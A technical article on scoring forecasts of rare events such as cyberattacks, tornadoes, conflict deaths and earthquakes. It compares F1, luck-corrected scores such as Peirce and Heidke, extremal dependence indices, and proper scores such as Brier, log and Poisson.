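The comparison also changed two things at once, because the weekly forecasts had both a shorter forecast period and a shorter aggregation window for scoring. To find out whether forecasting a week at a time helps, an evaluator would pool the weekly forecasts over the same months as the monthly ones. Even then, Goyal and colleagues' test could not have shown much benefit. In their set-up, forecasting weekly helped by letting a model use outside signals up to the previous week, but the models they compared used only attack history. The attack records came monthly, so the models usually had no new data from one week to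 the next.

### What a long window can hide

When a score from four events is too noisy, a longer window can reduce the noise by including more events, but it also makes the score slower to react. Suppose a system's F1 falls from 0.60 to 0.30 and stays there. A pooled score that covers the last twelve months and weights each month equally will be 0.575 after one bad month and 0.45 after six. The company may keep relying on the warnings for half a year before the decline is clear.

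A single figure for the whole period can also hide changes within it. Deb and colleagues' sentiment signals came first in 15 of 42 rankings over seven months, but 11 of those 15 were in the first three months.

Developers also change their systems. A team may retrain its model each month, or add or lose a data source, so a score pooled over a year may describe several different systems. Starting a new count at every major change scores each version separately but leaves fewer events for each. A team can avoid losing those events if it can run the new version on the old months without using later data.

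Pooling gives busy months more weight. Organisation B recorded 818 malicious emails in seven months, 426 of them in November. A system that caught all of November's emails and no others would have a pooled recall of 0.52, despite a recall of zero in the other six months. A system that caught every email except November's would have a pooled recall of 0.48. Averaging the monthly recalls reverses the order, giving 0.14 for the first system and 0.86 for the second. If the November surge was a single campaign, the pooled result depends largely on whether a system caught that campaign. But if each email was a separate danger to the company, the second system missed most of the danger. Publishing hits, warnings and events for each month lets readers calculate both figures.

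### Choosing where a window begins and ends

A calendar year is easy to understand and covers every season, but it can still be too short. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* describes a competition to forecast conflict deaths from July 2024 to June 2025. The organisers judged that one year would give limited data and scores that varied considerably over time, so they also asked for forecasts of each year from 2018 to 2023, made from data ending the previous October. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), which launched the challenge, reported in early 2025 that its leaderboard ranked the models both by month and over the whole July-to-June window.

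Scores from a single calendar year can mislead, as two of the organisers' own benchmarks show. One drew its forecasts from the past 20 years of data for all countries combined, so it gave peaceful and warring countries much the same forecast. The other used each country's own last twelve months. On the main error score, where lower is better, the all-country benchmark came first of four in 2022, with 120.25 against 124.00 for the country-based one. Over all six years, the country-based benchmark was clearly better, at 49.36 against 56.17.

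Even with six years of data, a single year decided one comparison. A benchmark that projected the last observed death toll forward had an average error of 158, compared with 57 for predicting no deaths anywhere. All of that difference came from 2023, when the benchmark's error was 679. Over the other five years its error averaged 54, slightly lower than the zero forecast's 57.5.

*The geometry of conflict* (2026) tests its conflict forecasts on four half-year periods from January 2022 to December 2023. It argues that three months may be too short for a warning system, while twelve probably exceeds the limits of reliable prediction. These are reasons to forecast six months at a time, but an evaluator can still pool the counts from all four periods into one score instead of scoring each separately.

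*Rolling windows* give more frequent updates, because each new score drops the oldest part of the record and adds the newest. ACLED, which collects data on political violence worldwide, describes an alert system that works this way in its *CAST methodology*. CAST forecasts the number of violent events in each country and province for six four-week periods ahead. ACLED publishes new forecasts every week, along with measures of how accurate earlier ones were. The four-week periods move forward a week at a time, so each shares three weeks with the one before.

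Because of this overlap, successive scores are not separate evidence. Twelve consecutive scores cover only 15 weeks, less than four full periods. If weeks were independent and equally variable, the event totals of neighbouring periods would have a correlation of 0.75.

A rolling score can also make one bad month look like a longer slump. Suppose a system issues four warnings a month for four events and normally gets two hits, so its F1 over three months is 0.50. If it gets no hits in one month, its three-month F1 will be 0.33 for that month and the next two, then return to 0.50. The chart shows three poor months and then a recovery, but the score rises only because the bad month has dropped out of the window.

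An evaluator can also close a window after a fixed number of events, say 20. Recall then rests on the same number of events each time, so its uncertainty varies much less from score to score. How many events to require depends on the size of the difference the evaluator wants to detect. But the time this takes is unpredictable. At Armstrong's rates, 20 malicious emails would take about two and a half months and 20 malicious destinations more than a year. If attacks stop, the window never closes, and any further false alarms go unscored. Organisation B, however, received 20 malicious emails every day and a half, on average, in November. A window that short could contain a single campaign, in which case the 20 emails would be closer to one test than to 20 separate ones. Setting a maximum length in months and counting campaigns instead of emails would deal with both cases.

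Pooling across regions, companies or event types collects more events without waiting longer. Conflict researchers do this routinely. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) tested forecasts on the twelve months from August 2024 to July 2025, when 77 countries had deaths from conflict. But the totals were very uneven, and Ukraine's 57,166 deaths were more than three times as many as any other country's. Any error score that grows with the death toll may therefore mostly measure how well a model forecast a few wars.

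Pooling can also reward a system for warning more often in places with more events, even if it can't predict when the events will happen. *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017) cites Hamill and Juras, who noted in 2006 that pooling data from different climates can make forecasts look more skilful than they are. Suppose attacks happen on 50 per cent of days at one company and 2 per cent at another. A system that warns at random, but at each company's own rate, has a pooled F1 of about 0.48. A baseline that warns at random at the overall rate of 26 per cent at both companies scores 0.26. The system scores nearly twice as high, though its warnings don't help either company predict which days are dangerous. Giving the baseline each company's own rate removes the false advantage.

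Pooling event types can hide a complete failure on the rarest one. Across all three attack types at Armstrong, DARKMENTION's pooled F1 was 0.29 and the baseline's was 0.23. If DARKMENTION had missed every malicious destination, its F1 would have been 0.24, still higher than the baseline's.

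## Yes-or-no scores that correct for lucky hits

Since 1884, weather forecasters have tried to correct their scores for the hits that random warnings would get by luck. Nearly all the resulting scores need a count of correct rejections, and they are as noisy as F1 when events are few.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

From March to May 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether tornadoes would occur in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, add up his monthly results:

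| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| No warning | 23 misses | 2,680 correct rejections | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6 per cent. In a letter to *Science*, a writer who signed as "G." replied that "an ignoramus in tornado studies" could do about as well by predicting no tornadoes all season. According to Finley's table, that forecast would have been right 98.2 per cent of the time.

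Yet Finley did have skill. The geologist G. K. Gilbert worked out that year how many hits to expect from luck. Tornadoes occurred on 1.8 per cent of occasions, so 100 warnings issued at random would get 1.82 hits on average. Finley got 28, about 15 times as many. In general,

chance hits = warnings × events / occasions

Several scores use this quantity or something close to it:

- The *critical success index* is hits / (hits + false alarms + misses), with no correction for luck.
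- The *Gilbert score*, also called the equitable threat score, subtracts the chance hits from the top and bottom of that fraction.
- The *Heidke score* starts from all correct forecasts, including correct rejections. It is (correct − correct by chance) / (occasions − correct by chance).
- The *Peirce score*, which the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed in 1884, is recall minus the false-alarm rate (the share of quiet occasions with a warning).

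For Finley, the Heidke calculation is (2,708 − 2,655.6) / (2,803 − 2,655.6), and the Peirce calculation is 28/51 − 72/2,752.

| Score | Finley | Always warn | Never warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Critical success index | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Gilbert | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Heidke | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Peirce | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these scores always rank systems in the same order. The critical success index is the F* that Lam and colleagues used for their intervals, so replacing F1 with it changes the numbers in a monthly ranking but not the order. The Gilbert score likewise ranks systems in the same order as the Heidke score.

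### The argument for the Peirce score

The philosophers Ebert and Milne argue that only the Peirce score is adequate for rare and severe events such as tornadoes and avalanches. They set three conditions for a measure of skill.

A score must correct for the hits that random warnings would get by chance. Accuracy doesn't, and a forecaster who never warns can score highly on it when events are rare. F1 doesn't either, so the same F1 can be much better than chance in one case and worse in another. Finley's F1 was 0.37, when random warnings would have scored about 0.02. In a month with events on 15 of 30 days, a system with 12 warnings and five hits also scores 0.37, but 12 random warnings would average 0.44.

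This condition requires a count of correct rejections. Ebert and Milne cite the statistician Ian Jolliffe, who defended F1 in 2016 as useful when that count is unknown, hard to define or so large that it dominates other scores. They accept F1 only when the count has one of these problems, and say that it usually doesn't in forecasts of rare and severe events. In cyberattack warnings, the count usually does have at least one of these problems.

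Their next condition is that a score should measure forecasts against what happened. They borrow the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the man's list, he has bought the wrong thing, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, that list is wrong. A forecaster is like the detective, because the forecast has to fit the events. A score should therefore start from the events and quiet occasions and measure how many the forecaster got right, as recall and the false-alarm rate do. Precision starts from the warnings and measures how many came true, and F1 mixes the two approaches by combining precision with recall.

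The Heidke score fails this condition in a less obvious way. Its correction for luck is based on Finley's 100 warnings, but its best possible result is 2,803 correct forecasts. That result is impossible with 100 warnings for 51 tornadoes, because at least 49 would be false alarms. Ebert and Milne call this incoherent, though they don't object to using the Heidke score to measure errors avoided. Random warnings would have produced about 147 errors, and Finley made 95, which is 36 per cent fewer.

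The detective example is less convincing as a reason to ignore precision. An analyst who receives a warning wants to know how likely it is to be right, and precision measures this. Ebert and Milne say they are judging the quality of forecasts, not their value to users, so their argument gives users no reason to disregard precision. They reject precision even as a tiebreaker between equally skilful forecasters, and prefer accuracy.

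Finally, they want a score to penalize misses more than false alarms, because failing to warn of an avalanche is usually worse than warning of one that doesn't happen. They compare two invented forecasts:

| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct rejections | Peirce | Heidke | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 500 | 0.823 | 0.619 | 0.625 |
| Forecast B | 5 | 1 | 5 | 500 | 0.498 | 0.619 | 0.625 |

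A, which has fewer misses, does better than B only on the Peirce score. The comparison is not quite fair, since there were six events for A and ten for B, so they cannot be forecasts for the same period.

A bigger difficulty is that the Peirce score weights misses and false alarms by how often the event occurs, regardless of the harm it does. Each miss lowers the score by 1 / events, and each false alarm lowers it by 1 / quiet occasions, so in Finley's tornado table a miss counts as much as 54 false alarms. The score would give misses much less weight for a common event that was just as dangerous, which Ebert and Milne accept would be a fault. An evaluator who knows the relative harm of misses and false alarms can set the weight directly with *F-beta*, a version of F1 that counts each miss as β² false alarms.

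### A forecaster who warns more often

Suppose another forecaster covers the same 2,803 occasions and issues 340 warnings, which get 40 hits and 300 false alarms.

| | Finley | Eager forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Precision | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| F1 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Gilbert | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Heidke | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Peirce | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The eager forecaster gets 12 more hits than Finley but raises 228 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra hit. The Peirce score still improves, because one extra hit raises it as much as about 54 extra false alarms lower it. With 40 hits, the eager forecaster could raise 719 false alarms and still match Finley's Peirce score, though only one warning in 19 would then be right.

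The same arithmetic gives a rule for when to warn. On an occasion with event probability p, a warning adds on average p / (number of events) to recall and (1 − p) / (number of quiet occasions) to the false-alarm rate. It therefore raises the Peirce score on average whenever p is above the base rate. For Finley's tornadoes, that means warning at any probability above 1.8 per cent. To maximize F1, a system whose best F1 is 0.37 should warn only above about 19 per cent. The low threshold may be right for tornadoes if a warning means an hour in a cellar, but it would be a poor rule for a security team that spends a day on each warning.

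In avalanche forecasting, the choice of score has affected which warning threshold looks best. Ebert and Milne reanalyse a 2004 study by Heierli and colleagues, whose method finds the past days most similar to today and forecasts an avalanche if at least k of them had one. The Peirce score was highest at k = 2 in Swiss data and k = 3 in Scottish data, while the Heidke score was highest at k = 3 and k = 5 respectively. Ebert and Milne recommend the lower thresholds. They concede that using the Peirce score leads to more warnings than using the Heidke score, and say that how many is too many depends on the event and on whether the public keeps trusting the forecasts.

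No single score can settle such a choice. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2014), in *Comments on “H. L. Wagner’s Unbiased Hit Rate”*, point out that even when the total number of occasions is known, a table like Finley's takes three more numbers to describe. They prefer to report recall and precision separately rather than combine them. With the base rate and the total, those two numbers let a reader rebuild the table and calculate any score from it.

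### Equitability

A score is *equitable* if every forecaster without skill gets the same expected score, whether they always warn, never warn or warn at random with any frequency. Gandin and Murphy introduced the idea in 1992. F1 is not equitable, since always warning scores higher than never warning.

Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010) explain in *Equitability revisited* that if one kind of random forecaster has a higher expected score than another, a forecaster with a little skill can rank below the higher-scoring kind. That forecaster would then do better to ignore the evidence and issue random warnings at the higher-scoring rate.

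They also show that the "equitable threat score" is not equitable. For example, suppose there are four occasions, two of them with events, and a forecaster issues warnings for two occasions chosen at random.

| Hits | Probability | Peirce or Heidke score | Gilbert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/6 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Average | | 0 | 0.11 |

Random forecasts have an average Gilbert score above zero because good luck raises the score more than bad luck lowers it. The average falls to zero only as the number of occasions grows without limit, a property that Hogan and colleagues call *asymptotic equitability*. It is below 0.01 once there are more than about 30 occasions. For example, it is 0.009 in a thirty-day month with four event days and five random warnings.

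Gandin and Murphy also required the score to be a weighted sum of the four counts, with weights that depend only on the base rate. Only the Peirce score and simple rescalings of it meet both requirements. Hogan and colleagues see no need for the second requirement, and without it the Heidke score is equitable too. They also show how to make other scores equitable by subtracting the average score of random forecasts and rescaling so that a perfect forecast still gets 1. In the tiny example, the Gilbert scores become 1, −1/8 and −1/2, which average zero.

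Equitability does not stop a forecaster from gaming a score. Jolliffe, in *Playing the score*, notes that a forecaster who switches some warnings to non-warnings at random, or the reverse, will lower the Peirce score, but asks whether this is the only way to depart from one's true beliefs. It isn't, because a forecaster can also add warnings on the most doubtful occasions, as the eager forecaster did. (For probability forecasts, no score can be both equitable and *proper*, meaning that honest probabilities do best on average.)

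### Extremal dependence indices

The Peirce score has a different problem when the definition of the event becomes more extreme. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, looked at 6,266 six-hour rainfall forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As they raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, recall and the false-alarm rate both fell towards zero, and so did the Peirce score, which is the difference between them. Competing forecasters of very heavy rain would therefore all seem to have almost no skill.

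Their solution is to measure how fast the hits disappear. Suppose a forecaster always issues as many warnings as there are events. Each time the base rate halves, perfect forecasts get half as many hits and random forecasts get a quarter as many. Most real forecasts fall somewhere in between. If H is recall and F is the false-alarm rate, the *extremal dependence index* is

EDI = (log F − log H) / (log F + log H)

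and the *symmetric extremal dependence index* is

SEDI = (log F − log H − log(1 − F) + log(1 − H)) / (log F + log H + log(1 − F) + log(1 − H))

SEDI also keeps the same value if the evaluator swaps the labels "event" and "non-event". Both indices range from −1 to 1. For very rare events, they approach the same limit, which is 0 for random forecasts. At Eskdalemuir the limit was near two thirds, which means each halving of the base rate cut the hits by a factor of about 2.3.

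EDI and SEDI use only recall and the false-alarm rate, so a change in the base rate alone doesn't affect them. In an example from Ferro and Stephenson, recall is 0.55 and the false-alarm rate is 0.05 in two periods, but the base rate rises from 10 to 30 per cent. EDI stays at 0.67, SEDI at 0.71 and the Peirce score at 0.50, while F1 rises from 0.55 to 0.66.

SEDI is undefined if any of the four counts is zero, so a month in which a system hits all its events, or none, has no score. The indices are also equitable only in large samples. For an earlier index of the same family, Hogan and colleagues found that random forecasts could average well below zero unless the sample was large enough to expect about ten hits by chance. Finley's table has 1.8 expected chance hits. A system that issues five warnings a month, with four event days a month, would need 15 months of data to reach ten.

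Ferro and Stephenson also insist that evaluators first *recalibrate* the forecasts so that there are as many warnings as events. This is easy with rainfall, because the evaluator can change how much forecast rain counts as a warning. An evaluator of cyberattack warnings could drop the least probable ones but could not add warnings that the system never issued. Without this step, the problem with eager forecasters returns, since SEDI is 0.75 for Finley and 0.83 for the forecaster with 300 false alarms.

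After recalibration, the number of false alarms equals the number of misses, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. Systems scored on the same month then differ only in their number of hits, and SEDI ranks them exactly as F1 does. The indices therefore add little to a monthly ranking, though they are useful for comparing forecasts of heavy rain with forecasts of very heavy rain.

### Rare-event-stable metrics

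A recent proposal focuses on the threshold at which a system warns. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, objects that the threshold that maximizes F1 rises as events become rarer, until the system hardly ever warns. The alternative is a family of "rare-event-stable" metrics, of which the main one is

recall / (α × false-alarm rate + 1 − α)

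The user chooses α, between 0 and 1, and a higher value penalizes false alarms more. The base rate does not appear in the formula, so it does not affect the best threshold. Nikolopoulos counts the Peirce score as stable by the same test, but that score has no α to adjust.

Nikolopoulos simulated base rates from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, with 2,000 runs for each setting. Each run had 100 events, or 20 at the rarest rates. When the simulated system had moderate skill, the best threshold for F1 ranged from 0.55 to 0.99. The best threshold for the new metric, with α at 0.5, varied much less and averaged 0.39.

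Whether a steady threshold is desirable depends on how harmful false alarms are assumed to be relative to missed events. In these simulations, events and non-events keep the same distributions of scores however rare the events are, so an event becomes less likely at any given score as the base rate falls. A score of 0.6 corresponds to a 24 per cent chance of an event when the base rate is 1 in 100, but about 1 in 33,000 when it is 1 in a million. At the lowest base rate, a system that kept its warning threshold at 0.39 would catch 91 per cent of events and raise about 86,000 false alarms for each one.

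That could be worthwhile only if a miss were extraordinarily expensive. Nikolopoulos assumes that the cost of a miss grows roughly in proportion to 1 / base rate, so missing an event ten times rarer costs about ten times as much, because in fields such as financial supervision a single missed crisis can do enormous damage. But a crisis does that damage because it is large, and rare events aren't always large. A stolen password costs a company about the same whether such thefts happen weekly or once a decade. Nikolopoulos acknowledges that with fixed costs, the threshold should move towards the extreme as events get rarer.

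The metric also doesn't correct for luck. Warning on every occasion always scores 1, because recall and the false-alarm rate are both 1, while never warning scores 0. With α at 0.1, Finley scores 0.61, which is lower than the score for forecasting a tornado every time. Finley beats that strategy only if α is above 0.46.

A stable formula can still give unstable results. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and the share of quiet occasions without a warning, has the same best threshold as the Peirce score. In theory that threshold doesn't depend on the base rate, but in the simulations with moderate skill it ranged from 0.24 to 0.60. Much of that variation is probably noise, because each run had only 20 to 100 events. In a test on 45,000 borrowers, Nikolopoulos removed defaults until as few as 42 remained. Relative to its average, the best threshold for the new metric varied by 35 to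 52 per cent, depending on α, compared with 34 per cent for F1. Nikolopoulos still calls the new metric stable and F1 unstable, because the new metric's thresholds were low and varied less in absolute terms.

### Four events are still four events

In a month with four events, each miss lowers both recall and the Peirce score by 0.25. The table shows every possible result for a thirty-day month with four event days and four warnings, scored by the day.

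| Hits | F1 | Gilbert | Peirce or Heidke | SEDI | Rare-event-stable, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.07 | −0.15 | undefined | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | undefined | 2.00 |

Here each hit gained or lost changes the Peirce score by 0.29, slightly more than it changes F1, because with a fixed number of warnings every lost hit is also a new false alarm.

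The correction for luck doesn't help with this, because it removes only the average amount of luck. Four random warnings get 0.53 hits on average, and the Gilbert score subtracts 0.53 whether or not the system was lucky that month. A system that picks its days at random will get two or more hits in 7.5 per cent of months, and in those months its Peirce score will be at least 0.42.

More quiet days would barely reduce the Peirce score's standard error. Hogan and colleagues give a standard error of 0.069 for Finley's tornado forecasts, and nearly all of it comes from the 51 tornadoes rather than the 2,752 quiet occasions. With four events and a recall of one half, the standard error is about 0.26.

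Changing the score also doesn't change the evidence of skill. If the numbers of warnings and events are fixed, all these scores rise with the number of hits wherever they are defined. The probability that random warnings would do at least as well is therefore the same for every score, as Hogan and colleagues point out. That probability is about 6 in 10²⁹ for Finley's warnings and 7.5 per cent for two hits from four warnings in the table.

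### Correct rejections in continuous time

Finley forecast for a fixed list of occasions, so anyone can count the correct rejections. For cyberattack warnings, the count depends on how the evaluator divides up the month, and so do all the scores that use it. The invented calendar with five warnings, four events and a one-day window shows how much they change:

| Occasions | Gilbert | Heidke | Peirce |
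|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Hours | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Infinitely short | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

As the occasions get shorter, the correction for luck disappears. The Gilbert score approaches the critical success index, the Heidke score approaches F1, and the Peirce score approaches recall. The Peirce score also gives misses more weight, with one miss counting as much as six false alarms when each occasion is a day and nearly 180 when it is an hour.

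The correction disappears because the formula for chance hits assumes that a warning has to fall in exactly the right hour, whereas the matching window allows a day either side. The formula gives 0.03 chance hits for the hourly version. If the five warnings had fallen on random days, one-to-one matching with the one-day window would have given 1.65 hits on average, so two hits are barely better than chance.

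An evaluator can avoid the problem by treating each warning as an alarm that lasts for the whole matching window. Recall is then the share of events that fall during an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of quiet time that the alarms cover. In the calendar, the alarms cover two of the four event days and 12 of the 26 quiet days. The Peirce score is 0.50 − 0.46 = 0.04, compared with 0.38 from simply counting days. This method doesn't match warnings to events one-to-one, so a single alarm can cover several events.

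If one-to-one matching matters, the evaluator can instead simulate random warnings, match them by the same rule as the real ones, and put the average number of hits into the Gilbert formula. Each simulation should contain as many warnings as the system issued. This method doesn't require a count of correct rejections, and it gives the calendar a score of (2 − 1.65) / (7 − 1.65) = 0.07. If the system uses the fact that attacks are more common on weekdays, the evaluator has to decide whether that counts as skill.

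Warnings that name a place raise the same difficulty, which Ebert and Milne call the scope challenge. A warning for a whole region is likely to come true but gives people little information, while a warning for one slope is more useful but concerns a much rarer event. Scores for regions therefore can't be compared with scores for slopes, even for the same forecaster.

The July 2017 baseline for malicious destinations hit two of four events and had three false alarms on 27 quiet days, which gives a Peirce score of 0.39 when counted by the day. But with a 39-hour matching window, its five alarms may have covered as much as 26 per cent of the month, so the score could be as low as 0.24. One more or one fewer hit would still change that score by 0.25.

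## Scoring probabilities instead of warnings

A company that gets a yes-or-no warning for Tuesday cannot tell whether the system put the chance of an attack at 40 or 95 per cent. If it gets no warning, the system may have put the chance at 1 per cent or just under the warning threshold. Precision, recall and F1 do not reflect these differences. CAUSE warnings were meant to include a probability, but it did not affect the monthly F1 rankings.

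Ignoring probabilities matters most when they are always low. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is comparable to the estimated chance of an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck there in 2009. A system that gave this probability but warned only above 10 per cent would have issued no warning, and a yes-or-no score would treat it the same as a system that put the chance at 1 in a million.

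### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The *Brier score*, introduced in 1950, is the average of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 40 per cent scores 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't.

The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, added up over all days. It is never above zero, and higher is better. A forecast of 40 per cent scores ln 0.4 = −0.92 if the event happens and ln 0.6 = −0.51 if it doesn't.

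Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can change only the first term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the expected penalty is lowest when they report the probability they believe. Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between p and x, a forecaster who believed the probability was 10 per cent would expect a penalty of 0.18 for reporting 10 per cent and 0.10 for reporting zero.

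The second term, q(1 − q), remains even when the forecast probabilities are perfect. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) warns that an observed score of zero is more likely to indicate a serious error than a perfect model. The term also makes the Brier score depend on the base rate. A forecaster who always states the base rate gets 0.09 when events happen on 10 per cent of days and 0.0099 when they happen on 1 per cent, so months with few events look better on the Brier score and worse on F1.

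A skill score corrects for some of this:

skill = 1 − (system's score / score of always stating the base rate)

The rescaled score is 0 for a system no better than the base rate and 1 for a perfect one. The formula works for both scores. But MacKay points out that rescaling also changes how much a given difference in skill is worth, and concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores across sets of events with different frequencies.

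The base rate should also come from earlier data. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, note that the Brier skill score is no longer proper if the evaluator takes the base rate from the period being scored, except in very large samples. The divisor is then smaller in months with few events, so errors in those months count for more and it pays to state lower probabilities. In thirty-day months, a forecaster who believes 10 per cent every day would get the best average skill by stating about 8 per cent. (This leaves out months with no events, when the skill score is undefined.)

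Ranking forecasters can also remove the incentive a proper score gives them to report honest probabilities. If only first place counts, a forecaster in second place near the end has a reason to exaggerate. MacKay, who was leading the World Cup tournament, switched to more cautious probabilities in the last few games to protect the lead. MacKay recommends collecting all forecasts in advance so that forecasters can't react to the standings, but even then, a team that cares only about coming first may prefer bold forecasts from the start.

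### A month with three events

Suppose a thirty-day month has three event days. The baseline gives a 10 per cent probability of an event every day. The system gives 40 per cent on five days and 4 per cent on the other 25, so both forecasts add up to three expected events. The table shows the system's scores according to how many of the three events fall on its 40 per cent days. To calculate F1, we count each of those five days as a warning.

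| Events on 40% days | F1 | Brier score (baseline 0.090) | Brier skill | Log score minus baseline's | Log skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.120 | −0.33 | −3.4 | −0.34 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.096 | −0.07 | −0.6 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.072 | 0.20 | +2.2 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.048 | 0.47 | +5.0 | 0.51 |

If two events fall on the 40 per cent days, the system gains 2.2 log units, meaning it gave the month's actual pattern of events about nine times the baseline's probability. If only one does, it gave the pattern just over half the baseline's probability. Moving a single event to a different day can therefore change which forecaster looks better.

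If the system's probabilities were exactly right, its gain would also average 2.2 over many months, but it would still score below the baseline in about 15 per cent of them. If the true chance were 10 per cent every day, its forecasts would contain no useful information, yet it would beat the baseline in about 15 per cent of months. Proper scores remove the incentive to misstate probabilities, but they are still noisy when there are few events.

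They do work for a month with no events, without the conventions that F1 requires. The baseline then scores −3.2 and the system −3.6.

### Expected counts and the Poisson score

A daily yes-or-no event is too crude for a company that receives several attacks a day. Organisation B received about 14 malicious emails a day in November 2017, so "at least one" was almost certain. The forecaster can instead state an expected count λ for each day. If y attacks happen, the *Poisson score* is

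λ − y ln λ

and lower is better. If the true average is μ, the expected penalty is λ − μ ln λ. Its slope, 1 − μ/λ, is zero only when λ = μ, so stating the true average is best.

That argument uses only the average, so the counts need not follow a Poisson distribution. Brehmer, Gneiting and colleagues make this point about earthquakes, which cluster as attacks do, in *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2023). The score remains valid when events cluster, but clusters make it noisier. Suppose one model forecasts two emails a day and another forecasts one. The first model scores better by 7.3 on a day with a twelve-email campaign, and the second scores better by 0.3 on an ordinary day with one email, so the campaign outweighs more than 20 ordinary days.

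Treating the probabilities in the three-event month as expected counts gives results similar to those from the log score. The system gains 1.9 if two events fall on its high days and loses 0.4 if only one does. Both forecasts expect three events in total, so the λ terms cancel over the month and the difference depends only on the three events.

MacKay suggests an equivalent formula for paying an earthquake forecaster. The forecaster always loses a fraction of the normal payment equal to the stated probability. If an earthquake happens, the forecaster also loses the normal payment multiplied by the natural logarithm of one over that probability. Raising the forecast from one in a million to one in ten costs the forecaster almost a tenth of the normal payment, but it reduces the extra loss if an earthquake happens from 13.8 times the normal payment to 2.3 times.

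### When a rare event had a near-zero probability

The Brier and log scores differ most when an event happens after a forecaster gave it a probability close to zero. A forecast of 1 in 100 then has a Brier penalty of 0.98, and a forecast of zero has a penalty of 1. Their log scores are −4.6 and minus infinity.

The next table gives each forecast's average extra penalty over a million days, compared with forecasting the true daily probability, which is assumed to be 0.001.

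| Stated probability | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.0001 | 0.8 | 1,403 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.003 | 4 | 903 |
| 0.01 | 81 | 6,738 |

A forecast that calls a rare event impossible gets a better Brier score, on average, than one that triples its true probability. Serafini and colleagues explain that the Brier score depends on the absolute difference between the forecast and the true probability, while the log score depends mainly on their ratio. They suggest the log score for alarm systems where overconfidence could lead to deaths, and the Brier score where it is less dangerous.

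The choice of score also depends on who will use the forecasts. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes the general result that a proper score adds up the losses of many imaginary users, each of whom acts when the probability passes a different threshold c. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. The log score weights each one by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a user who acts at 1 in 1,000 counts about 250 times as much as one who acts at 50 per cent. The log score therefore suits a city deciding whether to take cheap precautions against an earthquake, but it is less suitable for a company where nobody would act on a probability below 20 per cent.

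The main argument against the log score is that one event can decide a comparison. Zechar and Zhuang (2014), in *A parimutuel gambling perspective to compare probabilistic seismicity forecasts*, recall an example in which one forecast gives very high probabilities to 99 of 100 earthquakes and an extraordinarily low one to the last, while a second gives middling probabilities to all 100. The second can score better because of that one earthquake, which they find unsatisfying. But giving an event almost no chance is a serious mistake if the event happens, and whether it should outweigh 99 successes depends on how people would have used the forecast.

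A common remedy is to cap the penalty by scoring any stated probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when an event occurs. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, shows that the score is then no longer proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.0005 does better to say zero, because the penalty for an event is the same and the score on quiet days improves slightly. Raising all forecasts below 0.001 to 0.001 before scoring, on quiet days as well as event days, removes this incentive, but forecasters then gain nothing from distinguishing between probabilities below 0.001.

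### The parimutuel gambling score

Zechar and Zhuang proposed a different remedy, based on betting. The forecasts cover a grid of cells, and in each cell every forecaster stakes one unit. A forecaster who gives an earthquake a probability of p bets p on an earthquake and 1 − p on none. The forecasters then share the whole pot in proportion to what each staked on the actual outcome. If p̄ is their average probability, a forecaster's net return is

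- p/p̄ − 1 if there is an earthquake
- (1 − p)/(1 − p̄) − 1 if there isn't

A forecaster can lose at most one unit on a cell, so no single earthquake can ruin their score. Forecasters can also skip cells, and the score requires no separate reference model.

Serafini and colleagues prove that the score is generally improper. If the true probability is q, the expected return is

(p − p̄)(q − p̄) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

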